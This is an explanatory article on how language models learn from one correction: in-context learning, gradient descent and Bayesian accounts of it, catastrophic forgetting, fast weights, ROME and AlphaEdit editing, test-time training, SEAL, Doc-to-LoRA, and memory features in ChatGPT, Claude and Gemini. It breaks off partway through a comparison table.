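The theorem is exact, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything useful, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a model has before training. Even gibberish given to an untrained model "changes the weights" in this sense. Whether the change improves the answer depends on how training has shaped the attention layer.

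### Is it gradient descent under another name?

If reading a correction is equivalent to changing the weights, a frozen model may actually be fine-tuned as it reads, and "learning without gradient descent" may be the wrong description. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) proposed a version of this view and showed precisely how it could work in one simple case.

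The case is linear regression, where the model sees pairs of numbers and must find the straight-line rule connecting them. Suppose the context contains two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the question is what 3 should give. Someone training a rule y = wx by gradient descent could start from w = 0 and use half the average squared error as the loss:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (w x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad w \leftarrow 0+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$$

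With N = 2 examples and a step size η of 0.4, the new w is 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2. The prediction for 3 is therefore 6.

Linear attention reaches the same number without storing w. It is ordinary attention without the softmax, so each value is multiplied by its raw score. Here the keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are the outputs 2 and 4, and the query is 3. The scores are 3 and 6, the weighted sum is 2×3 + 4×6 = 30, and multiplying by the same 0.2 gives 6. The two calculations do the same multiplications in a different order. Gradient descent combines the examples into w and then applies w to the query, whereas attention multiplies the query by each key and then adds up the weighted values.

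This equality holds for any keys and values. Chlon and Huang (2026) state in *When Thoughts Become Memory* that what linear attention takes from its context is the result of one gradient step, starting from zero, on the squared error of predicting values from keys. Dherin and colleagues connect this equality to their own theorem. With suitably chosen weights in a linear-attention block, their implicit ΔW is exactly one gradient step on the regression problem in the context.

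A model that could do this might not do it in practice, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained linear-attention models on streams of random regression problems, typically with ten inputs and ten examples each. A trained single layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step, and after a simple rescaling, its weights matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand. Models with more layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer, and a modified form of gradient descent described them well. When the researchers restored softmax, the match was good but weaker. They say that their findings cover small transformers and simple regression, and they expect them to explain only part of in-context learning.

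In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent on a linear problem. They proved the same for ridge regression, which solves for the best rule directly while penalising large coefficients. They then trained a 16-layer transformer on noiseless problems with eight inputs. Its predictions agreed closely with ordinary least squares, the exact best fit, and much less closely with a single gradient step. Shallower models and noisier data led to different methods. So a transformer can acquire a learning procedure in training and run it on its context, but the procedure need not be gradient descent.

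### Why the two are still different

The general form of the claim is partly a matter of notation. Dherin and colleagues show that their weight changes, added one context token at a time, can be written as a series of gradient steps. They also point out that any series of additions can be written this way, by choosing a suitable loss for each step. For example, a £50 deposit in a bank account can be written as a gradient step on a loss equal to minus 50 times the balance, even though the account isn't being trained.

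They argue that their own gradients have more content than that, because each one measures how much a context token changed the attention output. In a regression experiment, they compared these implicit changes with real fine-tuning of the same layers on the same examples. Test error fell similarly, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. This shows that the implicit changes were useful on that task, which the algebra alone could not show.

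The context's effect also depends on the query, which is a more substantial difference. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights and uses it for every later query. Chlon and Huang show that in a transformer with softmax, the cache (the stored keys and values of the text so far) acts like a weight change whose step sizes are recomputed for each query. A fixed edit can only capture one version of that change, though it can be fairly accurate. Dherin and colleagues fitted a single fixed change to as many as 100 sample queries in a one-layer regression model, and it came closer to the context's effect on new queries as the number of samples grew.

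The stored weights also stay unchanged, so the effect ends once the software fully removes the correction from the context. As Chlon and Huang point out, cache entries computed after a passage contain information from it, so deleting only the passage's own entries leaves some of that information behind. The software has to recompute all the later entries as well. Even then, if the assistant has already replied "reading the day first, that is 5 June", that reply still shows that the date should be read day first.

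*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) compares the two kinds of learning more directly by adding real gradient steps while a model reads. The extra steps cut the prediction error of ordinary softmax models by 5–20% over a document, which suggests that reading a text and training on it are different enough in these models to be worth combining. In hybrid models that rely partly on linear attention, the gain was under 1%, and the paper concludes that the state these models carry forward as they read already does the adapting. That fits the mathematics, since the equality with a gradient step is exact for linear attention. The extra steps were no substitute for the text itself, however, since the updated weights retrieved nothing on eight tests of long-context reading and knowledge.

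So a frozen model may run a procedure that is mathematically the same as a gradient step on a small temporary problem, but the invoice lesson is still in its context rather than its weights.

### Choosing among tasks learned in training

Another explanation treats context as evidence about which task the model is facing. In this view, training gives the model a large repertoire of tasks, and the examples or corrections in a prompt indicate which one applies. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put it in terms of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. (This is a different group from the one that tested whether assistants forget on request.) For each possible concept c:

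$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_c p(\text{output}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt})$$

$$p(c\mid\text{prompt})\propto p(\text{prompt}\mid c)\;p(c)$$

The model's prediction is an average over concepts, and the prompt shifts the average towards concepts that would make such a prompt likely. For the invoices, suppose training has left the model with a 90% expectation that the month comes first and 10% that the day does. The context then shows that 03/04/2026 means 3 April. Say that text like this has a probability of 0.95 if the company writes the day first, and 0.05 otherwise, allowing for mistakes. The probability of day-first becomes

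$$\frac{0.1\times0.95}{0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.05}\approx 0.68$$

A second example of the same kind would raise the probability of day-first to about 98%. One correction can have a large effect here because both conventions were already familiar. If day-first had started at 0%, no number of examples would have raised it.

Xie, Liang and colleagues proved that predictions become optimal as examples accumulate, if training included the right concept and the examples distinguish it well enough from the others. Their proof covers artificial text from simple random generators. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that the proof does not show that models handle arbitrary natural-language prompts this way.

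In one experiment, small models were trained on artificial text built from five concepts. They learned in context when the prompt followed one of the five, but failed when it followed a concept that was not in the training data. Models trained on only one concept also failed, since their training had not required them to tell concepts apart. Reordering the same four examples could change a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The effect of a user's corrections might therefore depend on the order in which the software places them in the context.

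Later work confirms that transformers can come very close to ideal Bayesian prediction on controlled problems. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a trained transformer needed only three or four examples to predict almost as well as a predictor that already knew the task.

Some of the best evidence from real language models comes from tests in which researchers replaced the example answers in prompts with random ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that this lowered accuracy only slightly across 12 models, including GPT-3. The models seemed to use the examples to recognise the task rather than to learn the answers. Chlon and Huang explain that even with random answers, the examples show a model the format, the subject and the set of permitted answers.

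*Beyond the Black Box* reports that when researchers systematically swapped the labels on the examples in a prompt, smaller models often ignored the swap and kept to what they had learned in training. Larger models began to follow the swapped labels, according to Dherin and colleagues. A user's correction is much like a swapped label, since it contradicts the answer the model would otherwise have given. If a user corrects a date to put the day first, a small model might recognise that the conversation is about dates but still put the month first.

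### Learning something new

The explanations differ most about things that training did not cover:

| Explanation | What a model can pick up from context | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Any pairing that appears in the text, including invented words | Rules with no similar earlier example to copy |
| A learning procedure run on the context | New rules of a kind the procedure can fit | Other kinds of rule, or inputs far from those in training |
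| Selection among known tasks | Which familiar task applies | Tasks to which training gave no probability |

The explanations overlap more than the table suggests. In the regression experiments, training covered linear rules of every slope, so each rule had some probability, and "selecting" a rule was equivalent to fitting a new one. Akyürek and colleagues found that their largest models behaved like both Bayesian predictors and standard regression methods. To distinguish the explanations, researchers have to train a model on a limited set of tasks and then test it on a task outside that set.

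*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) demonstrates in-context learning with kernel regression. This method is simpler than a neural network and bases its predictions on similarity to its training examples. The learner saw 16 linear tasks. With little training data it learned roughly their average, with more it approximated a general solution, and with still more it memorised the 16 tasks. Memorising was the best strategy for the training objective because every training context came from one of the 16. It is a bad strategy for a new task because the learner will apply one of the old tasks instead. A learner's ability to handle something new may therefore depend on how much it has trained, as well as on what it has trained on.

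Variety in training data seems to help models learn in context. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) trained models on data generated through self-play, with no human text. The models improved at learning in context on all six test tasks, which included recalling pairs, reversing strings and finding a maximum. Models trained on fixed kinds of artificial data could not learn all six. One of these was good at recalling pairs, but this transferred little to the other tasks, which is roughly what would happen if a system had only a copying mechanism.

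Selection also leaves some room for novelty. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) accept that context cannot select a task with zero probability, but analyse two ways around this limit. One applies when the task is familiar but the wording isn't. In Indian English, "please revert with the numbers" asks for a reply, while a model that has read a lot of code may associate "revert" with undoing a change. If the user keeps to one meaning, each example adds evidence about the intended task, while the misleading word counts against it only once. The error in their idealised predictor then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. If every example contains a different unfamiliar term, each can add more confusion, and the examples may not overcome it.

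The other way is to combine tasks the model already knows into a new one. Suppose the company adopts a calendar of thirteen months with 28 days each, and asks for the date of the 100th day of the year. A model that has never seen this calendar can still find the answer through familiar steps. It divides 100 by 28, gets three full months with 16 days left over, and answers that the date is the 16th day of the fourth month. Tong and colleagues show that the errors of the separate steps add up, so one unreliable step can spoil a long calculation. They also assume that someone has already supplied the plan, so their result doesn't cover a user who explains the calendar in a sentence and leaves the model to work out the steps.

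## Changing the weights from a single example

A lesson in the context works only while the model can read it. Writing the lesson into the weights removes that limit, and people often assume that this requires gradient descent. It doesn't. Where a system stores a lesson and how it calculates the change are separate choices, and all four combinations exist:

| | Gradient descent | Direct calculation |
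|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Fine-tuning on the correction | Hebbian or fast-weight storage |
| Outside the weights | Training a stored cache while the model stays frozen | Saving a note |

A trained cache is a much smaller replacement for a long document's cache of keys and values. In *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), it is 10 to 100 times shorter than the text, and gradient descent adjusts only the cached keys and values. *Cartridges* (2025), which introduced the method, found that training a cache this way worked better than training an adapter. The lesson is stored outside the weights, but as numbers that nobody can read as they would a note.

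### How fixing one answer spoils another

A model with two weights can show the main difficulty. Its weights are w = (1, 1), and it answers a case x with w·x, the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. It correctly answers 1 for an old case, x₁ = (1, 0). For a new case, x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), it answers 1.4, and a user says the answer should be 0.4.

The loss is half the squared error on the new case. Its gradient is the error, 1.4 − 0.4 = 1, multiplied by x₂. One step at a learning rate of 1 gives

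$$w \leftarrow (1,1) - 1\times 1\times(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.4,\,0.2)$$

The new case now gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.4, as the user wanted. But the old case has fallen from 1 to 0.4, although nobody complained about it. This effect is called interference. It happens because both cases use the first weight, so lowering it for one lowers it for the other. The old answer changes by the learning rate times the error times the overlap x₁·x₂, which is 0.6 here. If the overlap were zero, the old answer would not have changed.

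Smaller steps don't help, because the weights follow the same straight path more slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 44 steps to bring the error below 1% of its original size. By then the old case gives about 0.41. Stopping halfway along the path would halve the damage to the old case but leave half the error on the new one.

A different change, to w = (1, −0.25), fixes the new case and spares the old one. It leaves the first weight alone and lowers the second by 1.25:

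| Weights | Old case (1, 0) | New case (0.6, 0.8) | A third case (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the start | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.2), one gradient step | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (1, −0.25), the edit | 1 | 0.4 | −0.25 |

The last column shows that if the model also had to get a third case right, the edit would do more harm to that case than the gradient step did. A model with only two weights cannot satisfy three unrelated constraints.

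The edit did better because its calculation took the old case into account. Gradient descent on both cases together, with small enough steps, also ends at (1, −0.25), the only pair of weights that answers both correctly, so gradient descent itself did not cause the interference.

### Catastrophic forgetting

In large models, the same interference causes catastrophic forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) taught a model six sets of facts in turn. After the five later updates, the model kept 19.3% of its original recall of the first set. When half of the training material in each later update came from earlier sets, it kept 84.8%.

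This remedy, called rehearsal, is the same as training on both cases in the small example. It requires keeping all the old material and leaves less training time for the new. Recall of the second set, measured just after training on it, fell from 45.8% without rehearsal to 38.1% with it. Rehearsal raised average recall over all 3,000 facts from 12.6% to 31.0%, but a model trained on all of them together reached 61.2%.

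Forgetting also depends on how far an update moves the model and where the training text comes from. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger moves cause more forgetting and that low-rank updates, which confine the change to a few directions, move a model less. The paper adds that a fact can disappear from a model's answers but leave a trace in the probabilities it assigns. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model trained on its own answers, generated during training, forgot less than one trained to imitate a fixed set of answers.

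A model can also fail by keeping an old fact it should have replaced. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls this "catastrophic memorizing" and tests it with facts that changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. GEPA, which only rewrites the model's instructions, picked up the changed facts best but lost some that had stayed the same. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the weights, preserved performance and averaged 1.6 points above the starting model.

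### Fast weights

Some networks write to their weights without measuring any error. The idea goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together. A simple version stores an input x with a value y by adding their product to a table of weights M:

$$M \leftarrow \lambda M + \eta\, y\, x^\top$$

Here η sets the strength of the new entry, and a λ below 1 makes older entries fade. The network reads the value for an input by multiplying M by that input.

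Suppose the same two cases are stored in an empty M, with λ and η both equal to 1. Storing x₁ with the value 1 gives M = (1, 0). Storing x₂ with the value 0.4 adds (0.24, 0.32), so M becomes (1.24, 0.32). M now returns 1.24 for x₁ instead of 1, and 1.0 for x₂ instead of 0.4. Both are wrong because the inputs overlap and the rule doesn't account for what M already returns. Before x₂ is stored, M returns 0.6 for it, which is 0.2 too high, so a gradient step would subtract 0.2 times x₂. This would make the value for x₂ exactly right but lower the value for x₁ to 0.88.

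Avoiding gradient descent doesn't prevent interference. Hebbian storage is exact only when the stored inputs don't overlap, and with overlapping inputs it can do worse than a gradient step.

Researchers mostly use quickly changing weights for short-term memory. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) describes "fast weights" that hold temporary memories because they change more slowly than a network's activity but much faster than its ordinary weights. *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) gives their update rule, which includes a factor λ that makes the memories fade. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes an older design in which a network with slow weights learns to program another network's fast weights. *Metalearning with Hebbian Fast Weights* (2018) comes closest to learning from a correction.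 Its network writes each labelled example into fast weights as it arrives, then uses them with its ordinary slow weights to label new inputs. This stores a lesson in the weights after one example, but if the update rule includes a fading factor, the lesson could be lost sooner than a saved note.

### ROME

To edit one fact in a language model, an engineer has to know which weights to change. Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing to look for them in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its original value, to see how much more likely "Seattle" became.

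Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came through the feed-forward layers rather than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that a feed-forward layer in the middle of the model works like a key-value store, in which the key represents the subject and the value contains what the model recalls about it.

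Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), adds an entry to this store. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it goes through three steps:

1. Run the model on short texts ending in "Space Needle" and average the layer's internal activity at the last token. This is the key, k.
2. Find a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the objective discourages changes to what the model thinks the Space Needle is.
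3. Change the layer's weight matrix W so that k produces v:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The matrix C summarises keys that the layer produces on ordinary Wikipedia text, and it steers the change towards directions that such text seldom uses. Without C, the formula has the same form as the implicit weight change that a context produces, and on the two-weight model it gives (0.4, 0.2), the same result as the gradient step. If C is instead computed from a sample of past keys that contains (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once, the formula gives roughly (0.79, −0.10). The output for the new case is still exactly right, and the output for the old case falls only to 0.79.

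ROME does not fit neatly into either column of the first table, because only part of it uses gradient descent. The second step runs up to 20 iterations of Adam, a form of gradient descent, to find v, the value to store. The third step then stores v by direct calculation. The whole edit took about two seconds on GPT-2 XL.

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning on 7,500 false facts, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They edited one fact at a time and tested the model on that fact, paraphrases of it, and facts about similar subjects that should not change.

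| GPT-2 XL | New fact | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Plain fine-tuning spread the new answer to unrelated subjects. Limiting how much the weights could change protected those subjects better, but the model often reverted to the old fact when the wording changed. ROME largely avoided both problems. The test is lenient, though, because an edit counts as successful if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

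The results also provide little evidence about the invoice lesson. ROME needs a subject, such as a person or a building, whose name supplies the key. "Dates in this company's files put the day first" is a rule for reading numbers, and Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They built ROME to investigate how models store facts, not as a practical training method.

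### Protecting old knowledge with AlphaEdit

ROME's formula limits damage to old keys but does not rule it out, and the damage adds up over many edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) confines each edit to directions that old keys don't use. The change to (1, −0.25) applied the same idea, leaving the first weight alone because the old case used only that weight.

They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀. From these they calculate a projection P, which removes from any proposed change Δ the part that would act on those keys. Because PK₀ = 0,

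$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the layer's output for every protected key stays the same, however large the edit. In the two-weight model, P would keep the second number of any change and set the first to zero. A further term in the calculation discourages changes that would disturb earlier edits.

The guarantee is only approximate in practice, because real keys use almost every direction at least a little. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free when the keys' use of it falls below a small cutoff. The projection also protects only facts whose keys resemble the sample. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, the model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 64.4% under ROME. But its score on similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, dropped from 89.5% to 67.9%. That is a large loss for a method that provably preserves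 old knowledge, although the score under ROME was lower still, at 49.4%.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures. They point out that the proof assumes the method has found the right key. If it picks the wrong token or layer, it protects the wrong directions. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer models, which they attribute to differences in design. Its protection weakened after about 5,000 edits.

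### Test-time training

Test-time training uses gradient descent to adapt a model to the input it has just received. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) traces the idea to 1992 work on local learning. The method became prominent in language models through ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each come with a few solved examples. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called it a dominant approach among entries that used language models.

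The solved examples for one puzzle are too few to train on directly, so the software makes more by rotating, flipping or resizing them. It fine-tunes the model on this small set, often through an adapter, and then runs the model on the unsolved puzzle. This form of test-time training changes the weights by gradient descent, but the software usually restores the original weights before the next puzzle, so the model doesn't retain what it learned.

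Related work uses weight changes in place of a long context. The model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) keeps training on next-token prediction as it reads, which compresses the text into its weights. Earlier training prepares its starting weights for this. On texts of 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) made such updates more precise without slowing training. Its models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, found a hidden passkey over 90% of the time in texts eight times longer than those in training. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) calculates its fast-weight update with a direct formula, so test-time training may not take repeated gradient steps when the model is in use.

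Agents can also update their weights partway through a task. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a text memory and also trains a small adapter as it works. It learns through reinforcement learning what to extract from its experience as training material. With models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, it did better on four sets of tests than agents with summaries or retrieval alone. This is some evidence that weight updates can help an agent that already has a text memory, at least in small models.

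### SEAL

Training a model directly on a new text often teaches it surprisingly little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggest that the model should first rewrite the text, much as a student takes notes before an exam. Their system, SEAL, trains a model to write notes, called self-edits, that work well as training material.

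SEAL has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes listing its implications. SEAL fine-tunes an adapter on the passage and the notes, then tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the text. The outer loop uses the scores to choose which notes to reinforce. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five sets of notes, and SEAL tested each set three times. It kept the best set for each passage and fine-tuned the model to write notes more like those. The researchers ran two rounds of this process.

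The questions and answers are necessary only for the outer loop. Once the model has learned to write good notes, it can absorb a new passage without them. Zweiger and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on 200 new passages and 974 questions, with no passage in the context:

| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
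| The passage and the model's untrained notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning on the passage alone barely helped. For single passages, adding the model's untrained notes raised the score by about 6 points, and training it to write better notes added another 7. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, is only 0.7 points on single passages, which is too small to be strong evidence with 974 questions. The 4-point lead on 200 passages is more convincing. But the researchers chose passages that the model could easily understand in context, so a score of 47% means fine-tuning failed to put much of that information into the weights.

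The researchers also tested SEAL on ARC puzzles, where a self-edit chooses how to vary the examples and how long to train. A model with 1 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles when it only had the examples in its context. With test-time training, it succeeded in 20% of attempts using settings it chose before reinforcement learning and in 72.5% using settings it chose afterward. The test was small, with 40 attempts on eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew test-time training could solve.

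When SEAL's model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it did not collapse. Zweiger and colleagues had not trained it to retain old material, and they suggest penalising forgetting in the outer loop or restricting updates as AlphaEdit does. The method is also slow, since testing one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds and each round of the outer loop took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

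SEAL is narrower than the term "self-adapting" suggests. The model chooses only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure applies them. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including the software around the model.

### Turning a document into weights

A faster approach is to train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the weight change directly. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) presents a hypernetwork that reads a document and outputs a small adapter for a frozen model. The adapter is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common type that stores the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices.

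The training target is the model's own behaviour when it has the document in front of it. For a document c, a question x and an answer y, the hypernetwork H learns to reduce

$$\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x,c)\;\|\;p_{\theta+H(c)}(y\mid x)\big)$$

KL measures how much the probabilities from the model with the document differ from those of the model with the adapter but no document. Reducing this difference separately for each document is called context distillation, and it takes many gradient steps each time. Charakorn and colleagues do the gradient descent once, over a large collection of documents, after which a new document needs only one pass through the hypernetwork. The update changes the model without gradient descent, but like in-context learning, it relies on extensive earlier training.

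On 100 reading-comprehension passages, Doc-to-LoRA took about 0.09 seconds per passage and reached 87% of the score the model got by reading the text. Ordinary context distillation with 100 practice questions took more than ten minutes per passage and reached 65%. Distillation on the exact test question reached 99%, but nobody would know that question in advance.

Several 2026 projects extend the approach. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the adapter for all layers at once instead of one at a time. *vSFT* (2026) is closer to the invoice case because it turns a supervisor's spoken or written feedback into adapters that repeatedly change an agent's weights during use. The paper notes that people can store and edit the lesson as ordinary text and generate the adapter only when they need it.

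The results get much worse when a system has to hold several lessons. In *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, written for MidBrain, a company that builds memory software, Derehag (2026) tested the published hypernetworks. Doc-to-LoRA adds the adapters of different documents together, and the sum affects the answer to every question, even when most of the documents are irrelevant. Gemma-2-2B, a small model, scored 0.74 out of 1 with only the relevant adapter, but 0.20 when the adapters of seven unrelated documents were added. It scored 0.87 when it had all eight documents as text, because attention could mostly ignore the irrelevant ones.

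Doc-to-LoRA mixed up facts even within a single document. On questions that the model could answer by reading the text, 46% of Doc-to-LoRA's wrong answers matched the right answer to another question about the same passage. The adapter seems to have stored the facts without reliably linking them to the right questions. With the invoices, it could apply one supplier's date format to another's.

Overlap between the adapters' directions may explain why they interfere so badly, since the damage in the two-weight model grew with this kind of overlap. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, found that adapters from hypernetworks point in similar directions even for different documents, whereas fine-tuned adapters are nearly perpendicular to one another. They get better results by first combining the hypernetwork's internal summaries of the documents and then generating one adapter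 from the combination.

Derehag's test on users' memories also favours combining conclusions before generating an adapter. The system kept records of past conversations as text and stored its general conclusions about each user as either text or adapters. Accuracy was 37.6% without the conclusions, 39.0% with them as text and 39.1% with a single adapter generated from all of them. Generating a separate adapter for each conclusion and adding the adapters together reduced accuracy to 27.4%, much worse than using no conclusions, though scaling the adapters down brought it back to 38.7%. Even when the adapters worked, they therefore added very little on this test, at most 1.5 percentage points.

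## Which deployed systems learn from one interaction

ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini can all carry a correction from one conversation into the next by using external memory, as MemPrompt did with GPT-3. None of their developers describes a feature that changes a model's weights in response to one user's correction. The products differ in when they save a lesson and how reliably they use it.

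### ChatGPT

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A user who corrected a date without asking ChatGPT to remember it might have had to correct it again a week later.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process to ChatGPT that it calls dreaming. It goes through a user's past chats and writes notes on what seems useful, whether or not the user asked it to. OpenAI released a more capable version in June 2026, first to paying users in the United States (Gangwar, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, 2026). This version also revises old notes, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is later changed to say that the user went there.

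Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, but the summary is incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for past context only when that seems likely to improve the reply. A question about a file dated 05/06/2026 doesn't obviously require the user's history, so ChatGPT might not use the day-first rule even if it is in memory.

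For a lesson like this, the older list has the advantage that saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what it keeps. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* therefore advises people to use saved memories for anything they always want ChatGPT to remember.

On OpenAI's own test of factual recall, the success rate rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 82.8% with the 2026 one, according to Glasp's *Your AI Is Dreaming About You*. Each question requires a fact about the user, so the 2026 system still failed on about one in six questions that depend on memory.

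### Claude

The current version of Claude's memory saves short topics while the user is still chatting. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who mentions that a deadline has moved to September. Claude takes the new date into account in the next conversation, without being told to remember it. An older version, which a few organisations still have, summarises conversations every 24 hours.

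Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If the invoice correction came up in one client's project, Claude could use it in chats outside projects but not in another client's project. By default, Claude does not save information about topics such as health or religion, and it never saves government ID numbers, even on request.

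Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts each session with two sets of notes. People write the first set in files named CLAUDE.md, which hold standing instructions for a project. Claude writes the second set, called auto memory, and one of its four categories is for user corrections. Anthropic recommends adding a line to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, so correcting Claude once evidently doesn't always prevent it from repeating a mistake.

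Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto-memory index, whichever comes first. The details are in separate files, which Claude opens when it needs them. These notes belong to one project on one computer, so the correction would not carry over to a colleague who works on the same invoices from another machine.

Longer procedures can go into skills, sets of instructions that load when the user calls for them or Claude selects them as relevant. A team could put the day-first rule in a skill for processing invoices. It could also write a rule that loads only when Claude works with files in a particular folder. The folder then determines which cases the rule covers, much like a condition in ripple-down rules, so nobody has to set a similarity threshold.

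### Dreaming in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is a service for companies that build their own agents on Claude, and these agents store their memories as files. Netflix's agents use these memories to carry over corrections that a person made partway through a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

After many sessions, these files fill up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Anthropic addresses this with a process called dreaming, which is separate from OpenAI's product of the same name. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that reads an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. The job usually takes a few minutes to a few hours and leaves the original store unchanged.

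Developers can let dreaming update an agent's memory automatically or have a person review the changes first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Dreaming is still a research preview.

Dreaming adds little to a single clear correction, because the agent could have saved the correction during the session. It is more useful for patterns that appear only across several sessions. If five agents each save a note about a different invoice from the same company, a dream could combine the notes into one rule about the company's dates. Dreaming could also turn an accident into a rule, and the example in Anthropic's documentation includes an instruction to ignore one-off debugging notes.

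Most of the evidence that these features help comes from customers. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, reported that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in tests with dreaming. Rakuten reported 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory. Anthropic's announcements don't specify the tasks or the starting rates, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from remembered lessons.

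### Gemini

Gemini users can enter a fact in the settings or ask Gemini to remember it during a conversation, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. A newer feature, Personal Intelligence, also draws on past chats and connected Google services. It gives the model only the information most relevant to a request, according to Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your life, not just answer questions* (2026). By June 2026, the feature also worked in spoken conversations, as 9to5Google reported in *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

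People can turn Personal Intelligence off for a single chat, but Google notes that Gemini can still use earlier parts of that chat as context. Turning off Personal Intelligence therefore doesn't stop Gemini from learning in context.

### The four questions

For the correction about invoice dates, the products compare as follows:

| Feature | One interaction enough? | Survives the session? | Reaches new dates? | Gradient descent? |
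|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories | Yes, most reliably on request | Yes, until the user deletes them | If the note states the rule and ChatGPT uses it | No |
| ChatGPT dreaming | Possibly | Yes, but the content can change | If ChatGPT treats it as relevant | No |
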